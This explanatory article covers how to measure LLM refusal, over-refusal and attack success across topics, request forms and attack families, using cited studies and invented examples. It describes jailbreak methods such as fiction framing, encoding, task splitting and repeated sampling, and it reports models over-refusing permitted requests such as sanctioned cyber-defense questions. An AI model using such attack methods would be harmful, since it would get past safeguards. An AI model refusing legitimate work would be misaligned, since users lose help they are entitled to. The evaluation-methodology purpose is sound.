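# Reporting refusal and over-refusal by category of attack and request

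## What do refusal and over-refusal rates measure?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to decline some requests, because much useful knowledge can also be used to do harm. For example, a model that can help an engineer secure a company's network can often help an intruder break into it. The developer writes a usage policy that sets out which kinds of help the model should decline. A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked. Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that the policy allows.

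Harmful and harmless requests often look alike. For example, programmers "kill" a process when they stop a running program, and on many systems the command is called "kill". A system should give this one-line command, which is in any beginner's manual, to someone who asks how to kill a frozen process, but it should give no instructions to someone who asks how to kill a person. A system that reacts mainly to the word "kill" will either refuse the first request or comply with the second.

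*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) covers 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in defending computer systems, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The three models in the study refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of prompts with equivalent meaning but no such words. Going by those figures, about one prompt in twenty contained the sensitive words, which is why the overall rate is close to the lower rate.

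### Four rates and their denominators

Most published results use some version of four rates.

| Rate | Count | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | requests the system refused | all requests in the set |
| Over-refusal rate | harmless requests the system refused | all harmless requests in the test |
| Benign accuracy | harmless requests the system answered or let through | all harmless requests in the test |
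| Attack success rate | harmful goals for which the system gave a harmful response within the allowed attempts | all harmful goals in the test |

A refusal rate means little unless the reader knows which requests were tested, because a high rate is good on harmful requests and bad on harmless ones. A judge (a person, a fixed rule or another model) classifies each response, so the judge's errors affect the rate.

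If every response to a harmless request is either an answer or a refusal, the over-refusal rate is one minus benign accuracy. This may not hold when a model answers only part of a request. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts a harmless prompt as over-refused if the model refuses it fully or partially, and lists the full and partial rates separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the developer's tests of those models, counts the prompts with which the model "declined to engage". If a model answers half of a question and refuses the rest, the same responses could produce quite different over-refusal rates under these two definitions.

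*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate counts goals met rather than attacks that worked. A goal is whatever the tester is trying to obtain, such as help with a phishing website, and the tester may try for it once or several hundred times. If a single try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 1% chance of success on each try, the probability of meeting the goal at least once in 392 tries is 0.98.

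The number 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported 89% success for their own attack and 31% for an established rival on the same model. They drew 392 responses per goal for their own attack and picked the most promising one, but drew only one for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 undisguised requests, with no attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. They sent each request fifty times, at a setting that makes the output very random, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The study that introduced those requests had reported 31% for the same model from one try each. The two teams used different judges, so the gap is approximate, but it is large enough that an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

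A response to a harmful request can be neither a refusal nor a success for the attacker, as when the model gives a useless answer or steers the conversation somewhere safe. A model can also refuse and do harm in the same response. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but then gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. The graders, who were deliberately strict, flagged many responses of this kind. Anthropic therefore reports a "harmless response rate" for this test, which is the share of harmful prompts where the response did not help with the harm, whether or not the model refused.

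### Why the rates come in pairs

Setting aside the mixed cases, every request in a test lands in one of four boxes.

| | System refuses | System answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | correct refusal | harmful response, which raises attack success |
| Harmless request | over-refusal | correct answer, which raises benign accuracy |

A system can score perfectly on either attack success rate or benign accuracy without reading the request. If it refuses everything, its attack success rate is zero, but so is its benign accuracy. If it answers everything, its benign accuracy is perfect, but it also complies with every harmful request. A defense is any training method, prompt or filter added to make a model resist harmful requests. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) concludes that a fall in attack success means nothing unless we also know how many harmless requests the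 defense refused.

Combining results on harmful and harmless requests into one accuracy figure can hide a system's failure to distinguish them. On a test with 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, a system that answers everything is 90% accurate. Reporting the results separately exposes this failure, as well as less obvious ones such as refusing at random. If a system randomly refuses 30% of all requests, its over-refusal rate is 30% and its attack success rate is 70%, assuming one attempt per goal and competent answers to the requests it doesn't refuse. Under these conditions, the two rates add up to 100% for any system that refuses at random, whatever share it refuses. A defense therefore demonstrates that it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones only if the sum is below 100%.

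Some benchmarks test both whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it answers harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 80,000 harmless prompts that tend to draw refusals, plus 600 toxic ones so that a model can't top the ranking by answering everything. Developers also report on both behaviors. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as a "Pareto improvement" over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones.

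More often, a change improves one rate and slightly worsens the other. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and then with the one from its consumer website. With the system prompt, the harmless response rate rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, while over-refusal on the harmless prompts tested rose only from 0% to 0.34%.

The over-refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless prompts the tester picks. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defenses, Self-Reminder and RPO. With either one, the model refused under 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the model refused 12.22% with no defense, and the defenses added 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points. Testing only on mathematics and code would have shown almost no over-refusal for either defense.

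The meaning of an over-refusal figure also depends on whether it is a level or a change. The defense in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* acts only when a detector fires. With the language model RWKV-6, the detector fired on none of 100 harmless but provocative prompts, so the over-refusal rate was 32.0% with or without the defense. Reporting only the change of zero would correctly describe the defense's effect but omit that the model still refuses nearly a third of such prompts.

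### Refusal by the model, blocking by a filter

A refusal can come from the model itself, as a result of its training, or from a safety filter. The filter is a separate classifier that reads requests or responses and can block the exchange regardless of what the model would have written. OpenAI, for example, describes a layered approach that combines refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection of misuse.

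A single refusal rate can combine refusals by the model with blocks by a provider's classifier, which look much the same to the user. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, separated them when screening six models on 7,664 prompts. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models both labeled it one. The study logged classifier blocks separately because nothing said in the conversation could undo them. Retraining the model would not affect a filter that blocks requests before the model answers, so anyone trying to lower a combined rate needs to know how much of it comes from the model and how much from the filter.

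The mixture can hide weakness as well as overcaution. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of several versions of one OpenAI model. With the full production safeguards, every version refused all of a set of requests about evading biological screening. With the system-level classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused them, but an updated version that OpenAI then supplied refused them all. A tester with access only to the finished product would have seen every version refuse every request, and could not have known that the early version's refusals depended mostly on the classifiers.

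Developers sometimes sell the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while approved organizations can apply for access to Mythos. An over-refusal rate for "the model" would therefore be ambiguous. For example, Anthropic measured the 0% rate for Fable 5.1 without the additional safeguards used in production, and warns in the same document that the cybersecurity classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses.

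Some filters do not end in a refusal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a launch announcement, describes a fallback in which a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries on some topics. Anthropic concedes that the fallback sometimes catches harmless requests, and puts it at under 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not an over-refusal rate, because the denominator is all sessions, harmful and harmless, and the user still receives an answer, though possibly a worse one. Fallbacks fit none of the four boxes well, so a careful test would count them separately.

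### Harmless under which policy?

A request's row in the table depends on what the developer's usage policy counts as harmful, so requests can change rows when the policy changes. For example, Anthropic allows users of Claude Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 had restricted. If a filter blocks such a search, that is a correct refusal under the older rules but an over-refusal under the newer ones.

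People outside the company may disagree with it about which requests the model should refuse, and therefore about which refusals count toward the over-refusal rate. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. If the model refused to help a virologist with a legitimate project that involved barred work, the company would score the refusal as correct, but the virologist would call it an over-refusal.

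The way a developer defines an error can hide such disputes. Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", and says it chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 out of caution. If Anthropic intends to block everything inside that margin, a harmless request that falls there is arguably not a false positive under this definition.

Attack success rates also depend on which prompts are counted as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten supposedly harmful prompts on political activities from a published test, for which the original study had reported success rates above 80%. Under the OpenAI policy that the study cited, answering was clearly prohibited for one prompt, borderline for seven and plainly allowed for two. A high attack success rate on such prompts may mostly reflect a model following its rules.

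### Topic, request form and attack family

Even when the policy on what to refuse is settled, a tester can't tell from the average refusal and over-refusal rates which requests the failures come from. To find out, the tester has to divide the test set, and three divisions matter most.

A request's topic is its subject, such as biology, fraud or self-harm. Anthropic sorts its single-message tests into 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was almost two percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5, and the breakdown by area shows that most of the gap came from illegal substances.

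Request form is how a request is framed, such as a direct question, a short story, a role play or a translation task. Form and topic vary independently. A worried parent or a crime novelist could ask about either poisons or locks. Form also affects what a model will do. Anthropic's reviewers found Claude Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the request was framed as an academic or historical exercise.

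An attack family is a group of attacks that share a general method. Some attacks reword a request or wrap it in a persuasive story. Others encode the request or add machine-generated strings that look like nonsense to a human reader. Some begin with innocent questions and escalate over many turns. Others simply repeat the request, as in the fifty tries above. Another method is to split a forbidden task into pieces that each look innocent. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, reported 11 candidate breaks, and 10 of them used this last method. In those 10, the policy allowed each request, and the model never saw the overall objective. Such cases are one more reason to count goals, since someone checking the requests individually would have found no violations.

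Topic and form apply to both rows of the table. Attack family applies only to the harmful row, because an attack is an attempt to get an answer the model is supposed to refuse. Form and attack family can still overlap. Many harmless users choose role play, and many attackers use it to disguise harmful requests, so a defense against the attack may also block harmless requests.

A cell is one combination of categories for which a tester reports a separate rate, such as harmless fiction about crime. The formulas stay the same, but the counts include only requests in that cell. For example, the over-refusal rate for harmless fiction about crime is the number of such requests the system refused divided by the number in the test. The number of cells grows quickly as categories are combined. Anthropic's 16 policy areas in seven languages make 112 cells for harmful prompts and another 112 for harmless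 ones, before any division by form.

The overall over-refusal rate is an average of the rates in the harmless cells, weighted by each cell's share of the harmless test prompts. Whoever assembles the test therefore sets the weights, often unintentionally. If 2% of the harmless prompts are stories, the refusal rate on stories can change the overall rate by at most two percentage points.

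## How can good averages hide a defense that refuses all fiction?

Any overall rate, including the attack success rate, depends on the cells in the same way. If cell c holds a share w_c of the test prompts and has a failure rate r_c, then

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where the shares add up to one. A defense can therefore look excellent if its benefits fall in a large cell of the harmful set and its costs in a small cell of the harmless one.

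### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 500 attacks, of which 300 present the harmful request as fiction and 200 do not. The fiction attacks succeed 60% of the time and the others 20%, so the overall attack success rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%. The tester also has 1,000 harmless requests, of which 30 ask for fiction. The model answers all 30 and refuses 10 of the other 970, so benign accuracy is 99%.

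The developer then adds a defense that refuses every request for fiction and changes nothing else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, fiction (300 attacks) | 60% | 0% |
| Attack success, other forms (200 attacks) | 20% | 20% |
| Attack success, overall | 44% | 8% |
| Over-refusal, fiction (30 requests) | 0% | 100% |
| Over-refusal, other forms (970 requests) | 1% | 1% |
| Benign accuracy, overall | 99% | 96% |

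The developer could truthfully announce that the defense stops more than four fifths of the attacks that used to work and lowers benign accuracy by three percentage points. Readers could not tell from these figures that the model no longer writes stories, or that attacks outside fiction work as well as before.

The 96% applies only where about 3% of harmless requests are for fiction. On a writing service where 40% are, the model would refuse 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 1%, or about 41% of harmless requests. On a bank's customer service line, where hardly anyone asks for fiction, it would refuse about 1%, and the defense might be a sensible choice.

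The 8% also depends on the mix of attacks, since it holds only if 60% of attackers keep using fiction after it stops working. If they all switched to the other methods, and their goals were no harder to reach that way, the attack success rate would be 20%. That is still well below fiction's earlier success rate of 60%, so the defense does provide some protection.

Adding the two failure rates together exposes random refusal but not this problem. Within fiction, the sum rises from 60% to 100%, the same as for random refusal, so the model has lost whatever ability it had to tell harmful stories from harmless ones. Outside fiction, the sum stays at about 21%, so the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones there. Yet the overall sum falls from 45% to 12%, which looks like a large improvement.

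### Why the test rewards refusing fiction

In the invented test, 300 of the 330 fiction requests are harmful (91%), compared with 200 of the other 1,170 (17%). Refusing every story is therefore usually correct, so the defense can score well without distinguishing harmful stories from harmless ones.

This kind of mismatch arises easily because testers tend to get harmful and harmless prompts from different places. Collections of attacks are full of stories and role play. Harmless prompts often come from general benchmarks, which contain little that looks like an attack. *Beyond the Prompt*, for example, found almost no over-refusal on reasoning, mathematics and coding questions.

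Image classifiers have the same problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appeared over water and land birds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way averaged 97.3% accuracy, but when the researchers split the test images into four groups by bird type and background, accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%. A network can classify most of these images correctly by relying on the background, much as the invented defense gets most of its test right by detecting fiction.

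### Matched prompts

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes test prompts as varying independently in how they are built (plainly, or using devices such as role play) and in whether their intent is harmful. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset with all four combinations. It includes tens of thousands of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to do what it would normally refuse).

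Testers can also compare individual requests by using matched prompts, which share a topic and a form but differ in whether answering would do harm. For example, one prompt could ask for a short story in which a character explains how to set up a phishing website, in enough detail to work, and the other could ask for a short story about someone who falls for one. If a model refuses both, the test gives no evidence that it can tell them apart.

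Suppose the tester in the invented example replaces the 1,000 harmless requests with 500 that match the attacks, so that 300 are fiction. Benign accuracy is still above 99% before the defense but falls to about 40% after it. The defense now raises the sum of the two failure rates from about 44% to 68%. The defense and the attacks are the same, so the change in harmless requests is what made the failure obvious.

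*WildTeaming at Scale* shows that real models can fail in this way. After safety training on harmful prompts alone, a model refused 10.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble unsafe requests mainly in their wording, but 54.4% of harmless prompts in jailbreak form. When the training also included harmless prompts of both kinds, the model refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in jailbreak form.

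Matching harmful and harmless requests by topic is not enough to expose a defense that refuses all fiction. *JailbreakBench* (2024) pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business plan with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used donations for personal gain. Such pairs are good for catching a model that reacts to keywords. But if a tester wraps only the harmful requests in fiction, every fictional request in the test is harmful, so refusing all fiction does not raise the defense's over-refusal rate.

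The harmless requests therefore need the same wrapping as the attacks. In WildJailbreak, the researchers rewrote harmless prompts with the method they used to turn harmful ones into jailbreaks. *DACE* (2026) has a model rewrite harmless prompts until they structurally resemble jailbreak attempts but still contain no harmful intent.

Without such prompts, good results against attacks can be hard to interpret. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight models a set of harmful prompts, first plain and then rewritten as jailbreaks. Three of the eight gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain prompts. These models may be robust, they may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or the judge may have made errors. The researchers also suggest that the models may have refused prompts because they looked like jailbreaks, whatever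 they asked for. Harmless prompts in the same jailbreak forms would help test this explanation.

Matched prompts control only for the features that the tester thought to match. If the harmful stories all happen to be longer than the harmless ones, a defense could pass by refusing long stories. Matched prompts are also a poor sample of real use. The 60% over-refusal rate in the matched version of the example applies to real users only if 60% of their harmless requests are for fiction. A matched set can help show what a defense reacts to, but predicting how often it will refuse users' harmless requests also requires data on what they ask for.

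### When the mix reverses a comparison

The mix of prompts can also make the weaker of two defenses look stronger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two developers each test their own defense on 500 attacks, some framed as fiction and some encoded, for example in a cipher.

| | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction attacks that succeed | 120 of 400 (30%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| Encoded attacks that succeed | 10 of 100 (10%) | 48 of 400 (12%) |
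| All attacks, pooled | 130 of 500 (26%) | 83 of 500 (16.6%) |
| Equal-weight average of the two rates | 20% | 23.5% |
| Worst-cell rate | 30% | 35% |

Defense A stops a larger share of both fictional and encoded attacks than defense B, but its pooled rate is much worse because fictional attacks, which are harder for both defenses to stop, make up four fifths of A's test and only one fifth of B's.

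Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, found an example in early figures from the pandemic. The share of confirmed cases that ended in death was lower in Italy than in China in every age group, but higher overall. Most Italian cases were in people aged 60 and over, who are much more likely to die, while most Chinese cases were in people aged 30 to 59.

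The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) sets out when such a reversal can happen. A pooled rate always lies between the lowest and the highest of its cell rates, so if A's worst cell were better than B's best cell, no mix could put B ahead. Here the ranges overlap (10% to 30% for A, 12% to 35% for B), so a reversal is possible, but only if the two defenses face different mixes. On the same mix, each cell has the same weight for both defenses, so A's lower rate in every cell gives it a lower pooled rate. On B's mix, A would let through 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%, against B's 16.6%. On A's mix, B would let through 30.4%, against A's 26%. Anyone who has the cell rates can do this calculation without running another test, but the pooled rates alone are not enough.

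Full reversals are probably uncommon. The encyclopedia cites simulations in which they occurred no more than about 3% of the time, with the caveat that this rate may not hold for real data, which researchers can divide up in many ways. Even without a reversal, a difference in mix can make a large gap look small or a small one look large.

### Attackers choose their category

The last three rows of the table summarize the same results in three ways. The pooled average weights each cell by its number of prompts, so it depends on the mix of prompts the tester collected. An equal-weight average avoids this by counting every cell equally. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which compares training data for models in several languages, averages its scores this way so that categories with more benchmarks don't dominate. But an equal-weight average still depends on how the tester defines the categories.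 If A's tester split the encoded attacks into two types, each with a 10% success rate, A's equal-weight average would fall from 20% to about 17% with no change in the defense. The worst-cell rate is the highest failure rate in any cell.

For attacks, the worst-cell rate is usually the right one to lead with, because an attacker who can choose the mix will put all the weight on the weakest cell. The weighted average then equals the worst-cell rate, which is the highest value it can take. Sagawa and colleagues use the same fact in training, where the worst result over all possible mixes of groups is the result for the worst group. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018), a report on testing image classifiers, illustrates this with made-up error rates of 3%, 11% and 99% under three attacks. The average is 38%, but an attacker who picks the third will almost always succeed.

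However, attackers choose their method but seldom their goal. Someone who wants help with a weapon gains nothing from learning that a model complies with requests for defamation. Maple and colleagues use one set of categories for the harm and another for the type of attack, and any type of attack can be used for any harm. It therefore makes sense to take the worst rate across request forms and attack families for each topic separately.

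Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, because a developer can't count on keeping the method secret. This rule is known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. Users of a commercial chatbot see only its replies, but not knowing which cell is weak often does little more than slow an attacker down. Suppose that a model is open to one attack family out of ten, which succeeds for 60% of goals, and that the other nine never work. An attacker who picks one family at random succeeds 6% of the time, which is also the equal-weight average, but one who tries all ten succeeds 60% of the time.

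Limiting the number of tries helps the defender. If the provider bans the account after three failed attempts, the attacker has a 30% chance of reaching the weak family in time, and so an 18% chance of success. Goodfellow discusses such bans and points out that attackers with their own copy of the model can search on it first, then use only the attack that worked. Attackers can also learn from one another. Maple and colleagues took all their attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and at least the published research is open to anyone.

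So 6%, 18% and 60% are each correct for some attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only if the tester specifies the distribution of goals and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. A tester who can show that attackers get few tries and have no copy of the model can reasonably report a lower figure for that situation next to the worst-cell rate. The burden of proof should be on the tester because an attacker who finds the weak cell can keep using it.

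The worst-cell rate can understate how often an attacker succeeds, because an attacker can combine methods. Goodfellow describes two attacks that each succeed on a different half of the examples. The worst rate for a single attack is 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds every time. In the fiction example, if the tester had tried every goal in both forms, with success rates of 60% and 20%, an attacker who used both would have reached between 60% and 80% of the goals. To find the exact figure, the tester has to try every method on the same goals and count a goal as met if any method works.

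### Users mostly do not

Few people with harmless requests would think to try different request forms until one works. Some can get around a refusal by rewording, as when a programmer writes "stop" a process instead of "kill", but a novelist who needs a chapter can't ask for it as a translation task. The mix of harmless requests depends on users' lives and jobs. To predict how often a service will refuse these requests, the tester should weight each cell by its share of real use on that service. Because these shares, called traffic weights, differ between services, the same defense refuses 41% of harmless requests on the writing service and 1% at the bank.

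A rare failure hardly matters to ordinary users, but an attacker can search for it. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion.

Weighting an average by traffic can make a small group of users almost invisible. If 3% of requests are for fiction, refusing all of them raises the average refusal rate by three points, the same as refusing an extra 3% of everyone's requests at random. But the random refusals are a minor nuisance for all users, while refusing all fiction makes the product useless to novelists. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) acknowledges the same trade-off in image classification, where an average weighted by group size reflects overall performance but makes differences between groups harder to see.

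Weighting by traffic can also improve a defense's average when the defense drives people away. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) studied systems that developers keep retraining on data from the users who remain, in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In one of their simulations, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Small random differences led slightly more people in one group to leave, so the next version fitted that group less well. After 500 rounds, almost nobody in that group was left.

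Even without retraining, over-refusal can make the average look better by driving users away. If half of the people who want fiction stop using the writing service, fiction falls from 40% of requests to 25%, and the over-refusal rate falls from 41% to about 26%, although the model is no better than before. A developer can avoid this by setting the traffic weights before adding the defense and keeping them constant.

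Reporting the worst cell's refusal rate on harmless requests would protect small groups, but that rate makes a poor headline figure. With enough cells, one will look bad by chance, especially if it contains few prompts. Another may cover requests so close to the limits of the policy that preventing serious harm means refusing some harmless ones. It is better to lead with the traffic-weighted average for a named setting and also set an over-refusal ceiling for every cell, with exceptions only where the developer gives a reason. The invented defense, with 96% benign accuracy, would pass on the average but exceed the ceiling for fiction.

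## Do defenses learn to recognize harm or a surface feature of attacks?

The invented defense refuses stories because many attacks are stories. It reacts to a surface feature, which often accompanies harm in a test but does not make a request harmful. Other examples are the word "kill" and a string of gibberish. A real defense might also react to a surface feature, refuse more requests of every kind, or get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Any of these can lower the attack success rate, so finding out which one happened requires results on harmless requests.

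In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak filters, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that evaluations mostly measure how many attacks a filter stops and frequently overlook how many harmless prompts it blocks. The review also describes early filters that relied on a surface feature. They measured a prompt's perplexity, which is how improbable the text looks to a language model, so they worked only against attacks that contained unreadable strings. Many newer attacks use ordinary sentences. In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, Mai, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter against six attacks on seven models. The filter did not change the attack success rate in any of the 42 combinations. It also caused no extra refusals of harmless prompts, so a tester who looked only at over-refusal would have rated it highly.

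### Better discrimination or more refusal?

It is harder to see what most defenses react to. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tested 28 defenses on LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that reads images as well as text. They asked the model whether it would comply with or refuse each query, and recorded the probability it gave to refusing. For each defense, they calculated how much the average refusal probability changed for harmful and for harmless queries, and whether the two sets of probabilities moved further apart. They call a rise for both kinds of query a "safety shift" and a wider gap between them "harmfulness discrimination".

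Safety reminders and extra safety training mainly made models refuse more often, whether or not the request was harmful. Rewriting the query, for example by adding a caption for the image or an analysis of the user's intention, widened the gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests. Adding random noise had little effect.

The researchers also recorded how the model responded. These results are for the smaller of two versions of LLaVA-1.5 on the MM-SafetyBench test, with the sum of the two failure rates added.

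| Defense | Harmful queries stopped | Harmless queries answered | Sum of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 96% |
| Training on VLGuard, a safety dataset that emphasizes refusal | 100% | 9% | 91% |
| The same, plus 5,000 general instructions | 97% | 43% | 60% |
| A different safety dataset, plus demonstrations in the prompt | 60% | 90% | 50% |

Training on VLGuard alone stopped the model from answering any harmful queries, but hardly improved its ability to tell them from harmless ones. Its rates of answering harmful queries and refusing harmless ones add up to 91%, close to the 100% expected from refusing at random. Adding general instructions to the training data kept nearly all of the protection and restored some of the answers to harmless queries.

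A safety shift can still be useful. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal probability reaches 0.5, and harmful queries score 0.4 and harmless ones 0.1. A defense that adds 0.2 to both leaves the gap unchanged, but the model now refuses every harmful query and no harmless ones. Something like this may have happened on MOSSBench, a second test whose harmless queries look suspicious. Safety training, which Long and colleagues class as a shift, lowered the sum of the failure rates from 89% to 62%. Intention analysis, which they class as discrimination, lowered it only to 81%, because the model still answered four fifths of the harmful queries. Response rates on both kinds of query are therefore a better guide to how well a defense works than its type of mechanism.

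Mai and colleagues measured those rates for seven defenses. Their harmless set has 500 prompts, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama 3 refused 19% of them without a defense, 76% with Self-Reminder (which adds a reminder to behave responsibly), and 95% after extra training on synthetic safety data. The six attacks already succeeded less than 5% of the time without that training, and they succeeded slightly more often with it.

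These refusal rates are higher because the researchers counted answers that included a partial refusal as refusals, and because half of the 500 prompts are labeled "controversial", so refusing some of them may be right. But the controversial prompts alone can't explain the result. Even if the retrained model refused all 250 of them, it would still have had to refuse 225 of the 250 harmless prompts to reach 95% overall. By the same reasoning, the model with Self-Reminder refused at least 52% of the harmless prompts.

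Some refusals had nothing to do with the user's request. A defense called ICD, which adds an example of a refused request to the prompt, raised Llama 2's refusal rate from 46% to 91%. The researchers read the responses and found that the model was refusing the example instead of the user's question.

### Alarming words and harmful outcomes

In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate wording from harm with 150 groups of four requests. Each request combines a background sentence that sounds alarming or calm with a question that would or would not be harmful to answer. The most informative requests are the calm but harmful ones and the alarming but harmless ones. A model that reacted only to wording would answer all of the first kind and refuse all of the second, while a model that reacted only to harm would do the opposite.

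The study covers 12 open models. These four span most of the range.

| Model | Calm but harmful requests refused | Alarming but harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82% | 65% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 80% | 38% |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 31% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 9% |

All 12 models refused the calm but harmful requests more often than the alarming but harmless ones, so the outcome mattered more than the wording in this test. Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on surface signals and neglect consequences, which they call "consequence-blindness", but this seems too strong. Still, a model that refuses 65% of harmless requests with alarming wording makes many mistakes, and models in the cyber defense competition refused prompts with sensitive words far more often.

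### Attacks from a different source

Another way to find out what a defense has learned is to test it on attacks from a collection its developers did not use. A defense that has learned the quirks of one collection should do worse on another.

*The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) examined this question in models that read images. One defense trained on VLGuard data cut attack success on a version of LLaVA-1.5 from 90.4% to zero on FigStep, a separate dataset that puts harmful instructions into pictures of text. But defended models also often declined to describe harmless images. A defense that refuses nearly everything will stop attacks it has never seen, so testing on held-out attacks shows whether a defense recognizes harm only if the test also includes held-out harmless requests of a similar kind.

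Some near-perfect results may also come from the scoring. Guo and colleagues instructed models to answer as usual and then say "I'm sorry". Measured attack success fell almost to zero because the scoring looked for refusal phrases.

The largest reported drop in accuracy on new prompts is in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). Young tested ten safety filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 written for the study. Most of the new prompts present the request as business, research or something similarly respectable. The best filter overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

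Part of the drop comes from the different mix of prompts. The public set has 500 harmless prompts (38%), while the new set has only 10 (7%). A filter that lets almost everything through will therefore score much worse on the new set, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts. Young's totals are enough to estimate that share separately.

| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
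|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The last two columns are ranges because they depend on how many of the ten new harmless prompts each filter classified correctly. For LlamaGuard-3-8B, the 26-point drop in accuracy shrinks to about zero. For the other two filters, most of the drop remains, so the mix of prompts can't be the main explanation.

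Young argues that the filters have overfitted to public benchmarks, and that some may have seen the test prompts during training. The public prompts tend to ask openly for something harmful, while the new ones avoid explicit terms. If the filters learned to spot those terms, they would do worse on the new prompts, as they did. The filters that did best on the public prompts also fell the most, as expected from overfitting, but the score of a filter that catches only a fifth of harmful prompts can't fall far.

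The new prompts may be harder. Young wrote them with framings that seemed likely to work, and the ten filters together made errors on 96.8% of the business-framed ones. Published prompts can be hard too, since a set of jailbreaks collected from the internet in 2022 and 2023 produced errors 56.9% of the time on average. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove that the filters had seen the public prompts, and that a difference in style could also explain the gap.

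Some of the "errors" may be correct decisions. The new prompts that a filter was supposed to block include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, which is ordinary safety advice. In another, someone whose grandmother has died asks for a refund after the deadline. A third asks how the hero of a thriller could build a new identity. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but that doesn't mean the filters' own policies prohibit these requests.

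The study is therefore good evidence that a high score on public prompts doesn't guarantee a high score on other framings, but weak evidence about why the scores differ. A better test would use the same harmful goals in both styles, so that differences in the goals couldn't explain a gap in scores, and would include matched harmless requests.

### Protection that varies by attack and topic

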